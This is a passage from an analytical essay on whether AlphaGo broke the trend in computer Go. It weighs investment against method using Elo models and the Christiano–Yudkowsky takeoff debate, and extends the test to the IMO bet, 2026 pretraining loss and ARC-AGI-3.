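Here $g_0$ is the old pace and $n_0$ is the old team size. If $a$ is 1, doubling the team doubles the pace. If $a$ is below 1, each extra person adds less than the one before, and if $a$ is above 1, each adds more. A value below 1 seems likely, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.

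Christiano's figure of about 3,200 points for AlphaGo Zero's gain falls to 2,800 after his two-year deduction for match computers. If DeepMind needed three years, it gained 933 points a year, or 4.7 times the old pace of 200. With a team ten times as large,

$$10^{a} = 4.7, \qquad a = \log_{10} 4.7 \approx 0.67$$

This is a reasonable value. It means a tenfold increase in staff produced a bit less than a fivefold increase in speed, which can be explained without a breakthrough.

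But the result depends heavily on the tenfold figure, so the table repeats the calculation with the other comparisons of effort given earlier.

| What is counted | Increase | Value of $a$ needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's work added to that of all the leading programs | 2 to 8 times | 2.2 to 0.74 |
| People, compared with a team of two | 10 times | 0.67 |
| Staff spending, compared with one earlier team | 16 to 150 times | 0.56 to 0.31 |

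If DeepMind only doubled the total work on Go, then $a$ would have to be 2.2, and doubling the staff would make progress more than four times as fast. That is hard to believe without some change in method. Ordinary diminishing returns can explain the pace only if total work grew by a factor of more than 4.7. Estimates of the increase for the field as a whole range from well below that figure to well above it.

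We can roughly check the exponent $a$ against earlier teams. If $a$ were 0.67, MoGo's four full-time developers should have improved their program about 2.5 times as fast as a lone programmer. MoGo did improve quickly at first, but by 2012 Zen, with one main programmer, had overtaken it. MoGo may not have kept all four developers for long, so this is only mild evidence that before deep networks, team size mattered less than the model assumes.

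### Does progress fit the total amount of past work?

The other model uses the total effort so far instead of the current team size. Suppose a program's strength, $S$, rises by a fixed amount each time the total number of person-years, $E$, doubles:

$$S = S_0 + k\log_2 E$$

This gives diminishing returns, because each doubling takes more work than the last. Suppose DeepMind put in 40 person-years by October 2017, which is near the middle of the range that the earlier staffing assumptions imply. If the whole field had put in 100 before that, the total rises to 140, and DeepMind added

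$$\log_2\frac{140}{100} = 0.49 \text{ doublings}$$

If the right comparison is with one program that had received 10 person-years, the same 40 person-years raise the total to 50. That is 2.3 doublings, almost five times as many.

Converting doublings into Elo requires a value for $k$. Suppose that each year before AlphaGo, new work added 10% to the total, both for the field and for a single program. A 10% increase is 0.14 doublings and came with a gain of 200 points, so a full doubling would add about 1,450. The table shows the model's resulting predictions, assuming 12 person-years for AlphaGo Fan.

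| | AlphaGo Fan | AlphaGo Zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted gain if the field's 100 person-years count | 240 | 710 |
| Predicted gain if one program's 10 person-years count | 1,650 | 3,380 |
| Actual gain, with extra match hardware taken off | about 960 | about 2,800 |

Extra effort explains a quarter of the jump for either version if we count the whole field's effort, and more than all of it if we count only one program's. These figures depend on our assumptions. For instance, if the field's total effort had grown only 5% a year, each doubling would correspond to a larger gain, and the field's extra effort would explain about half of AlphaGo Zero's gain.

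Christiano's remark is therefore too generous. Both formulas are reasonable, and each can be made to fit or fail, with its form unchanged, by choosing whose work to count. He had a single programmer in mind as the starting point, the count that best suits his argument.

Neither count is quite right. DeepMind began with much of what the field had learned, not just one program's experience, because its team had read the published research and several members had helped produce it. But a lot of the field's 100 person-years went into writing and tuning the same things several times over, and that work should be counted only once.

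Tian and Zhu had put perhaps 1.3 person-years into Facebook's Darkforest by January 2016. If only a program's own history counted, Darkforest should have been over 4,000 Elo points weaker than a program with 10 person-years behind it, but it ranked one grade below Crazy Stone. Newcomers evidently benefit a great deal from earlier work, which favours the larger count and leaves more of AlphaGo's jump unexplained. A defender of the investment explanation could answer that Darkforest did so well because it had a deep network, but that answer credits the method.

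A starting total of about 15 to 20 person-years would fit AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero fairly well, though the figure was chosen to produce that fit. It is at least plausible as a measure of useful, unduplicated work, because it is more than any single program had received and much less than the whole field had.

### Did the money follow the idea?

Both models treat staff as the cause and playing strength as the effect. If managers instead assigned more people because of an early success, the models would overstate the effect of staff by including gains that came from the idea behind that success.

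Yudkowsky made a general version of this point in his discussion with Christiano. He wrote that a slightly worse system may well exist before a breakthrough, but it may not be the one whose exciting result leads a board to invest $100 million. A small technical difference can then determine which system gets the investment.

DeepMind's author lists suggest that something like this happened on a smaller scale. But the early success was modest. Judging by its win rates, the December 2014 program was only about level with Pachi, even with search. Nearly all of the improvement from that level to professional strength came when more people were working on the project.

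Other groups had much the same idea at about the same time, so one can compare what happened with different amounts of money.

| Group | People | Result by January 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clark and Storkey, Edinburgh | 2 | A network that predicted moves |
| Detlef Schmicker | 1 | A network that predicted moves, shared with other programmers |
| Tian and Zhu, Facebook | 2, with help from an engineer | Darkforest, 5 dan on KGS |
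| DeepMind | 4, then 15 to 20 | AlphaGo Fan, 5–0 against a professional |

The best evidence for the investment explanation is that all four groups knew in 2015 that deep networks could predict Go moves, and DeepMind, which had the most people and computers, went furthest by a wide margin. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of investment, because DeepMind's people were also unusually expert, the groups had different aims, and only DeepMind got a value network to work.

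Even the idea of a value network had occurred to someone outside DeepMind. In the mailing-list thread about the paper by Silver and colleagues, one programmer recalled that Schmicker had posted about training a network on win rates in February 2015, eight months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. Baudiš wrote in the same thread that even a tenth of the self-play games and training behind DeepMind's version would be a bit of a problem for a lone programmer. Schmicker was at least pursuing the right approach, but nobody can say whether he would have solved the overfitting problem with more computers.

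Money alone might not have led others to deep networks. Ingo Althofer, a mathematician on the list, reminded a colleague that about a year earlier he had advised against making them a central topic of a joint proposal. He now called this the worst failure of intuition in his mathematical life. Schmicker had asked a friend with a doctorate in neural networks whether such networks could replace pattern matching in Go, and the friend had said they would probably not generalise well. Schmicker thought the new networks had succeeded because of their size, and that this had misled everyone's intuition.

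That explanation makes money and method harder to separate. If only large networks worked well, people with small budgets would have run small experiments, got poor results and reasonably concluded that the idea was bad. A bigger budget would then have helped DeepMind find the right method as well as carry it out.

Brundage also suggested that a project like AlphaGo may only have made sense around 2015, once computers were fast enough and MCTS and neural networks had improved. If so, companies put little money into Go partly because nobody could show them a method that would win. Calling neglect the cause of the jump therefore leaves out why the neglect ended when it did.

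### What is left after removing the hardware?

Brundage was unsure how much stronger AlphaGo was than earlier programs on equal hardware, but guessed "probably some". He relied on the weakest version that DeepMind tested, which had one GPU, and called it only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. A second GPU more than tripled its lead over Crazy Stone, so his comparison greatly understates the gain on hardware that a hobbyist could buy.

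He also used DeepMind's tests to forecast the match with Lee Sedol. He extended the line relating GPUs to Elo and estimated that giving the same program about five minutes per move, instead of the two seconds in the tests, might raise its rating to around 3,500, close to Lee's level. He expected DeepMind to improve the algorithms as well, and it did. AlphaGo Lee was later rated 3,739 at about five seconds per move, so it did not need five minutes per move to pass that level.

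So about 2,800 of AlphaGo Zero's 3,200 points remain after subtracting the effect of the match hardware. Not all of this gain can be credited to method, as supporters of the breakthrough explanation would like, because it includes any gain from the extra training compute and from three years of work by a large team. When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Demis Hassabis said it showed how much progress was possible "even with less computing power", in a statement carried by the Future of Life Institute (2017), but that is true only of the computers used in matches.

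The remainder is better read as everything nobody has measured, which includes the new method but also good engineering, expert staff, failed experiments and training compute. Magnus Persson, a Go programmer on the mailing list, was most impressed by the engineering needed to combine so many parts, and said he had neither the time nor the resources to train neural networks himself. David Fotland ranked AlphaGo with the invention of MCTS. Both were looking at the same paper, and neither had more reason than the other to play down his field's earlier work.

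An AI researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) thought AlphaGo was a bigger advance in AI technique than Deep Blue, and called it the first clear hybrid of deep learning with a search algorithm. Calling it the first overstates its novelty, because Maddison and colleagues had already published such a hybrid, though without a value network.

Baudiš gave perhaps the most useful answer, because he changed his emphasis while writing it. At first he said that huge computational resources were a big part of AlphaGo's success. In a follow-up he added that hardware is hard to turn into playing strength, as anyone who had tried to run MCTS on a cluster could confirm. He concluded that DeepMind had, if anything, undersold in its paper how well its approach used extra computing power in training.

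If Baudiš is right, subtracting the gain from hardware doesn't isolate the method, because it also removes some of the method's contribution. Part of what was new about AlphaGo was that money could improve it. The older programs gained two or three stones from a cluster but little from more machines after that, so a company could have spent far more on them without making them much stronger.

### Would the explanation have fitted any result?

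Yudkowsky told Christiano that after any sudden advance, people who expect smooth progress will look back and point to earlier systems that seemed to lead up to it. He thought the process would always be continuous on some measure, but "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways". In a brief reply to Brundage on Twitter in 2020, he had treated AlphaGo as a break in the trend.

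The two models illustrate his worry. Someone free to choose the exponent, or whose work to count, could have made the investment explanation fit a jump half as large or twice as large. Christiano admitted part of the problem, saying that he did not know in much detail what had happened in Go and that his claim about the curve was "enough of a retrodiction that I shouldn't get too much credit". Brundage's position has a similar weakness. He wrote that it was not obvious whether AlphaGo departed from a properly adjusted trend, but nobody had calculated such a trend.

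The general idea did predate AlphaGo, though. In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), Brundage asked how hardware, software and human effort combine to produce progress. The paper appeared in December, the month before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, so he did not invent the adjustments to explain away a surprise. Champandard's experts had also expected a company's money to matter. But neither Brundage nor the experts made a numerical prediction that AlphaGo could have proved wrong.

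One can also test the argument without relying on anyone's memory. If neglect had left Go full of easy improvements, DeepMind's early work should have produced larger gains per person-year than its later work. On the rough figures used above, 12 person-years of work on AlphaGo Fan produced a gain of about 1,200 Elo points over Crazy Stone, or 100 per person-year. The next 28 person-years added about 2,000 points, or 73 per person-year.

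The returns fell, as Christiano would expect, but only slightly. Training compute rose several hundredfold over the same period, so one might have expected each person to achieve more. The result slightly favours the investment explanation, but a different guess about how many people worked full-time could easily reverse it.

### How steady progress could look like a jump

AlphaGo may have improved gradually during 2015, but outsiders saw one large step because DeepMind published no versions in between. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano similarly said that the size of each visible step in AI products depends on arbitrary decisions about when to release them. A fast-improving new competitor looks unremarkable if it publishes just before overtaking the leader, but sensational if it waits a year.

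The ratings of the later versions suggest that progress inside DeepMind was fairly even. AlphaGo gained 595 points in the five months from October 2015 to March 2016, or 119 a month. It gained another 1,119 points in the ten months to January 2017, or 112 a month. Both rates were well above the old pace of about 17 a month.

At 115 points a month, the program would have taken ten and a half months to go from Crazy Stone's level to AlphaGo Fan's, so it would have passed Crazy Stone around the end of November 2014. But the program DeepMind described that December was about level with Pachi, and so somewhat weaker than Crazy Stone. Progress during 2015 was therefore probably a little faster than in 2016, but of the same order.

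These averages cover many months and could hide large steps, such as the addition of the value network and the later change of network design. The monthly rates may be nearly equal partly by chance, since there are only two of them and they include hardware changes.

A steady pace does not favour money over method either. A large team making one small improvement after another would produce it, and so would a team with a new idea every few months. It does weaken one argument for the breakthrough explanation, that AlphaGo's sudden appearance shows a sudden insight, because the suddenness outsiders saw came partly from DeepMind's choice of when to publish. AlphaGo's lead over the earlier trend depends on how strong the program was on a given date, not on how often DeepMind had reported on it.

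Even if DeepMind's progress was smooth, outsiders could not see it. In early February 2016 another Go programmer, Darren Cook, was still trying to work out on the mailing list when DeepMind had started on Go. He suspected that it had begun only after its video game project wound down, around February 2015, and that a fairly large team had then needed just six to eight months. He was off by at least a couple of months, since DeepMind's first Go paper had come out in December 2014. He could not have forecast AlphaGo even with a correct formula linking progress to staff and spending, because he didn't know DeepMind's figures for either.

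## Would a well-funded field be spared such jumps?

Heavy funding probably makes jumps like AlphaGo's rarer, but it does not rule them out. Christiano expects well-funded fields to improve smoothly. He was right about one early test. He lost a bet on another, but he had said in advance that it would prove little about such fields. The strongest evidence against him came in 2026, when the prediction errors of OpenAI's language models began to shrink about seven times as fast as before.

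### From Go to a general rule

In the September 2021 discussion that Yudkowsky and Christiano published, Christiano used "pull an AlphaGo" to describe a large lab taking the record from lone programmers, as in his account of Go. This implies that a field should go through such a jump only once, because the next challenger has to beat the lab. He thought even that jump was worth only a few years of progress.

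Christiano later split the rule into two claims, in his November 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky. The first is that a giant jump is surprising when many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress. The second is that many people will usually be working on a problem if it is worth a lot of money. AI will advance smoothly only if both claims hold, since a valuable problem that investors had overlooked could still produce a jump. Christiano said both describe what is typical and have exceptions.

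He also gave a rough financial test. He is surprised when a research budget produces something worth far more than it cost, but a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked for its success.

Christiano ranked several areas of AI research by how crowded they were. From least to most crowded, they were learning Atari games from very little play, language modelling in 2016, image recognition in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and image recognition in 2021. He expected work on any AI close to transforming the economy to be far more crowded than any of these. He estimated that even language modelling in 2021 was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry, and he found it quite plausible that ten competent people could significantly outperform Google Translate.

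So the rule allowed for some jumps in the AI of 2021, which made it hard to test at the time. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he proposed a test, he was told that the current world was too different from the future one.

### Innovation and industry

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published a discussion held a week after the first. In it, Christiano agreed that he and Yudkowsky differed over "innovation" and "industry". An innovation is a new device that a few people get to work, such as the first aeroplane. In an industry, such as chipmaking, many competitors make many small improvements. Christiano argued that innovations rarely have large effects while they are still innovations. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was turning into an industry. He thought this also helped explain why so few people had worked on aeroplanes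 before.

The atomic bomb is the hardest case for him, and he admitted it was closer to a pure innovation than almost anything else. But he pointed out that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He also doubted that the first bombs were a huge improvement per dollar.

His own estimate that the project took only a couple of percent of total munitions spending weakens this defence, because a small share of a very large budget, spent on an unusual idea, produced a weapon that the rest of the budget could not. Yudkowsky added that someone could surely find a graph on which nuclear weapons look like ordinary progress, for instance by dividing destruction by the whole industry's spending.

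Yudkowsky's main reply was that the best investment often lies outside the part of a field where everyone is competing. The first atomic pile was a tiny part of military research, and the Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of transportation research. He saw AlphaGo the same way. Plenty of companies were spending billions on better software in 2015, but "no other medium-sized team of 15 people with corporate TPU backing" was building anything like it.

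Christiano answered that spending on "better software" is irrelevant to Go, because hardly any of the money went to Go. He said the comparison would hold only if people were ignoring the most powerful uses of AI altogether, not just looking in slightly the wrong place.

Yudkowsky could imagine AI developing like chipmaking, with many firms each adding small improvements along a known path, but he objected to treating that as the default. He noted that even in chipmaking, where competing firms had invested billions, first Intel and then the Taiwanese company TSMC had gained a lead over everyone else.

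### Where does a field end?

Both men were by now arguing about what counts as the field. A reader who commented on the transcript of their November conversation objected more generally that the rule's predictions depend on where one draws the field's boundary. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but flight as a whole, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. If a small group made a sudden advance in AI, a supporter of the rule could say afterwards that the group's particular technology had been uncrowded, so no such advance could disprove the rule.

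Go has the same problem. About a dozen people worked on the leading Go programs in 2014, so if the field is computer Go, AlphaGo was a jump in a neglected field. But its networks came from deep learning, where Google, Facebook and others were already investing heavily. If the field is deep learning, AlphaGo was one of many applications of a well-funded technology and had little effect on the field's average progress.

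Other commenters defended the rule. One argued that progress is jumpier in a narrow field because in a broad one the jumps in different parts average out. The objector accepted this but thought that some parts matter far more than others, so the average can still jump. The Manhattan Project may have been a small step for military technology on average, but the part it advanced had an outsized effect.

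Another commenter proposed judging startups as a group instead of looking only at the winners. If startups earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, that would count against the rule, but if they averaged 10%, their successes would look like ordinary rewards for risk. The objector replied that progress would then be smooth only in expectation and could still come in jumps.

The objector's most damaging point was that crowding could be a result of smooth progress rather than its cause. A field that offers many small, profitable improvements becomes crowded because many people can contribute, while a field that needs a few large ideas has room for few people. More money for a field with a few large discoveries left would not make those discoveries any smaller. Go before AlphaGo fits this fairly well. MCTS had dozens of settings to tune, many programmers tuned them, and progress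 was fairly steady until a different method arrived.

### Can people see a new method coming?

Christiano argued that a new technique usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. In a small field nobody pays attention to it until it takes the lead, but in a big one people notice early and invest heavily in it well before it catches up. An observer of a big field can therefore follow both techniques and estimate when the new one will pass the old. He gave solar power, digital computers, self-driving cars and deep learning itself as examples.

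How much warning this gives depends on how fast the new technique improves. If it starts $D$ points behind and gains $h$ points a month while the old one gains $g$, it catches up after

$$t = \frac{D}{h-g} \text{ months}$$

Suppose a new kind of Go program had started 400 Elo points behind the MCTS programs, which gained about 17 points a month. At AlphaGo's rate of about 115 points a month, it would have caught up in roughly four months. At 50 points a month, it would have needed a year. The early investment that Christiano expects in a big field would make the new technique improve faster, leaving less warning before it caught up.

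Deep networks in Go did start out worse. Without search, the network that the DeepMind and Google team published in December 2014 lost most of its games to Pachi. The team released nothing more until January 2016, so outsiders could not follow its progress in between. Christiano allowed for this kind of surprise, writing that a private project might put in, say, 20 person-years before announcing anything. That is close to the 7 to 17 person-years that AlphaGo Fan probably took. He thought such surprises were becoming rarer as AI grew.

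He also conceded that AI might well look fairly different within 20 years, though probably not within five. The objector replied that this makes progress predictable over the next year but not over the next decade. Their disagreement was narrower than it seemed. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), reports that Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, by which he meant that the world economy would double in a single year without first having doubled over four years.

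### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky had already used AlphaGo in an older dispute. In 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI system could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. As Yudkowsky recalled it in October 2017, Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components to matter more than a system's basic design. On this view, a single laboratory could not pull far ahead, because it would need parts that many other companies had developed.

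AlphaGo Zero seemed to him to contradict this. It became stronger without using human games or the centuries of Go knowledge in them. It was also simple enough for one laboratory to build. The speed also struck him, and he wrote that he would have lost money betting against it.

Hanson replied that their debate had been about a system that outgrows everyone else across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy, whereas Go is one narrow task. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that do particular jobs far better than people, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, and he had never doubted that people would find more. He argued that most useful software consists of complicated combinations of these tools, and that managing the complexity is the hard part. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past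 rates of progress.

He was right that Go was weak evidence about general ability, and DeepMind's lead did not last, since Facebook reproduced the method within two years. But his estimate of centuries now looks much too long. The models of 2026 write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, and they are all made in one fairly simple way, by training a large network on text and then refining it, so Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about design. The other half of his argument has less support, because several companies have built such models and none has a large lead over the others.

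### How to test the rule

A sudden gain counts strongly against Christiano's rule only if the field was already well funded, the effort did not multiply at the same time, and people had measured progress long enough to know the trend. The table applies these conditions to four cases.

| Case | Was the field already well funded? | Did effort rise sharply at the same time? | Was the measure new? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
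| EfficientZero, 2021 | No | Probably somewhat | About two years old |
| Olympiad gold medal, 2025 | Language models yes, theorem proving no | Yes, for mathematics | Old contest, few earlier AI results |
| Pretraining loss, 2026 | Yes | Yes, but computing alone cannot explain the gain | No |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Yes, for the models | Probably | Yes |

### EfficientZero: a jump that shrank

In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a result that would falsify Christiano's view. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million frames, so at face value EfficientZero was a 2,000-fold improvement in data efficiency.

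The two programs had not reached the same scores, however. The writer Gwern estimated that MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to play equally well. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about four times and two times, so another factor of four was not unusual. A small academic group, not MuZero, had held the record for learning from so little play, and Christiano thought that simply combining the group's method with MuZero's would have beaten that record. DeepMind published a similar result soon afterwards.

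Comparing the programs at equal performance removed almost all of the apparent jump. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years did not challenge Christiano's view, and conceded "a Bayes point", a little credit for the better forecast.

His remaining objection was that if a larger gain would have been excusable because nobody had worked hard on the problem, then the advance that leads to very powerful AI could also come from a neglected area. Christiano accepted that his view depends on this not happening, which he called "definitely a load-bearing assumption".

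### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. They have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. They staked only their reputations as forecasters, measured in bits:

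$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

Yudkowsky would earn one bit if an AI won gold, which would double his weight relative to Christiano's. Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit if none did. The stakes were unequal because both men thought a gold medal unlikely.

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, reaching the gold-medal standard. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the Olympiad certified Google DeepMind's result, while OpenAI did not enter and tested its model on the problems itself. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the model had worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access.

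Christiano had listed his conditions for conceding in a comment on the prediction market page about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He required full solutions within the contest's time limits and said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. According to a later comment under the bet, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the outcome, so Yudkowsky won.

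Christiano wrote in 2022 that the bet had little bearing on progress in crowded areas, because investment in theorem proving had been low and there was practically no trend to extrapolate. He wrote this more than three years before he lost, so it was not an excuse for losing. But he also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very fast transition to powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. That would multiply the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the one bit (a factor of 2) he had staked.

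The result did not look much like AlphaGo's jump. Google had reached silver standard a year earlier by solving four problems. As Willison notes, people first had to translate those problems into formal mathematical language, and two specialised systems then took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 a single general model read the problems in English and finished within the time limit. The AI worked very differently, but it solved only one more problem, and two competing companies achieved that result in the same month.

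Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes the step look smaller still. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and the 2025 result was consistent with that forecast.

He seems to have been wrong mainly about speed. On the market page he wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Rapid progress in visible steps is compatible with his rule.

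The bet is also an example of the boundary problem. Theorem proving was a neglected field in 2022, and a forecaster looking only at its own budget would have expected slow progress, or an AlphaGo-like jump once somebody invested. Instead, the money came mostly through general language models. OpenAI's researcher stressed that its method was not specific to the task, so a crowded neighboring field had in effect financed progress in theorem proving.

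### Pretraining loss in 2026

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and pretraining loss measures how bad its predictions are. Christiano brought up this measure in 2021, when he asked Yudkowsky whether curves of loss against model size would look unusual when AI reached what Yudkowsky calls the core of general intelligence. Yudkowsky asked in return whether transformers, the network design behind today's language models, had made the curves jump. Christiano thought they had not made the curves jump by much, though he had few graphs to go on.

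In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which records its base models' loss on company code they had not seen. METR, which evaluates AI systems, used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025.

If the faster pace lasted nine months, it produced as much progress as 63 months at the old rate, ending about four and a half years ahead of the trend. AlphaGo Fan was three to six years ahead of its trend. The comparison is loose because loss and Elo measure very different things.

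Could OpenAI simply have bought the gain with larger computers? Researchers have found that the part of the loss that training can remove, $L$, falls roughly as a power of the training compute, $C$:

$$L = aC^{-b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore removes the same fraction of what is left, so the gains shrink as the loss falls, and METR notes that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of compute would have to grow at least seven times as fast. Suppose compute had been growing fourfold a year, the long-run rate that Sevilla and colleagues found from 2010. It would then have had to grow by a factor of

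$$4^7 \approx 16{,}000$$

in a year. No company can expand that quickly, so better methods or better data must explain most of the change.

The field also met Christiano's standard for being well funded. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development. He said that once companies were investing hundreds of billions, it would be hard to pull ahead, "though could still happen". In November 2026 Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

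A defender of the rule could answer that research effort had multiplied in a new way, because AI systems now do some of the research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Christiano had predicted something like this. He expected AI to double the speed of AI research, then double it again in perhaps six months and again in three.

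The timing fits that answer poorly. The faster fall began in early 2026, when the agents still failed at about three-quarters of those tasks. According to OpenAI's post on loss, an avalanche of AI-made advances in pretraining could conceivably start in 2027. AI help probably contributed, but it is unlikely to explain all of the faster fall.

This is the best evidence so far that a heavily funded field can break its trend. But it is one company's record on one kind of text, and loss can fall seven times faster without usefulness growing seven times faster. The loss also began to fall faster without a sudden drop, whereas AlphaGo's published results jumped. The commenter who raised the boundary objection had expected new ideas to work this way, changing the rate of progress without an immediate jump. Someone who followed the loss month by month could have seen the change early, but OpenAI did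 not publish the record until November.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When it launched, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve all of the puzzles and that the leading AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

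This is much weaker evidence of a broken trend, even though it looks more abrupt on a graph than anything in Go. Nobody can calculate a trend lead for a test that is eight months old. A score near zero also doesn't show how close the models were to succeeding, since a model that can almost solve a puzzle can score the same as one that is nowhere near solving it. The designers wanted puzzles that people could solve and current models could not, so the scores had to start near zero.

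Some of the rise came from engineering around the model. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. So two rivals made most of the gain in the same few months, as Christiano would expect in a crowded field.

The speed still matters to anyone who hopes to anticipate new abilities. Christiano's argument relies on people noticing a technique while it is still worse than the alternatives. They can't follow progress on a test where every model scores close to zero, and in this case scores rose from near zero to the top in less than a year.
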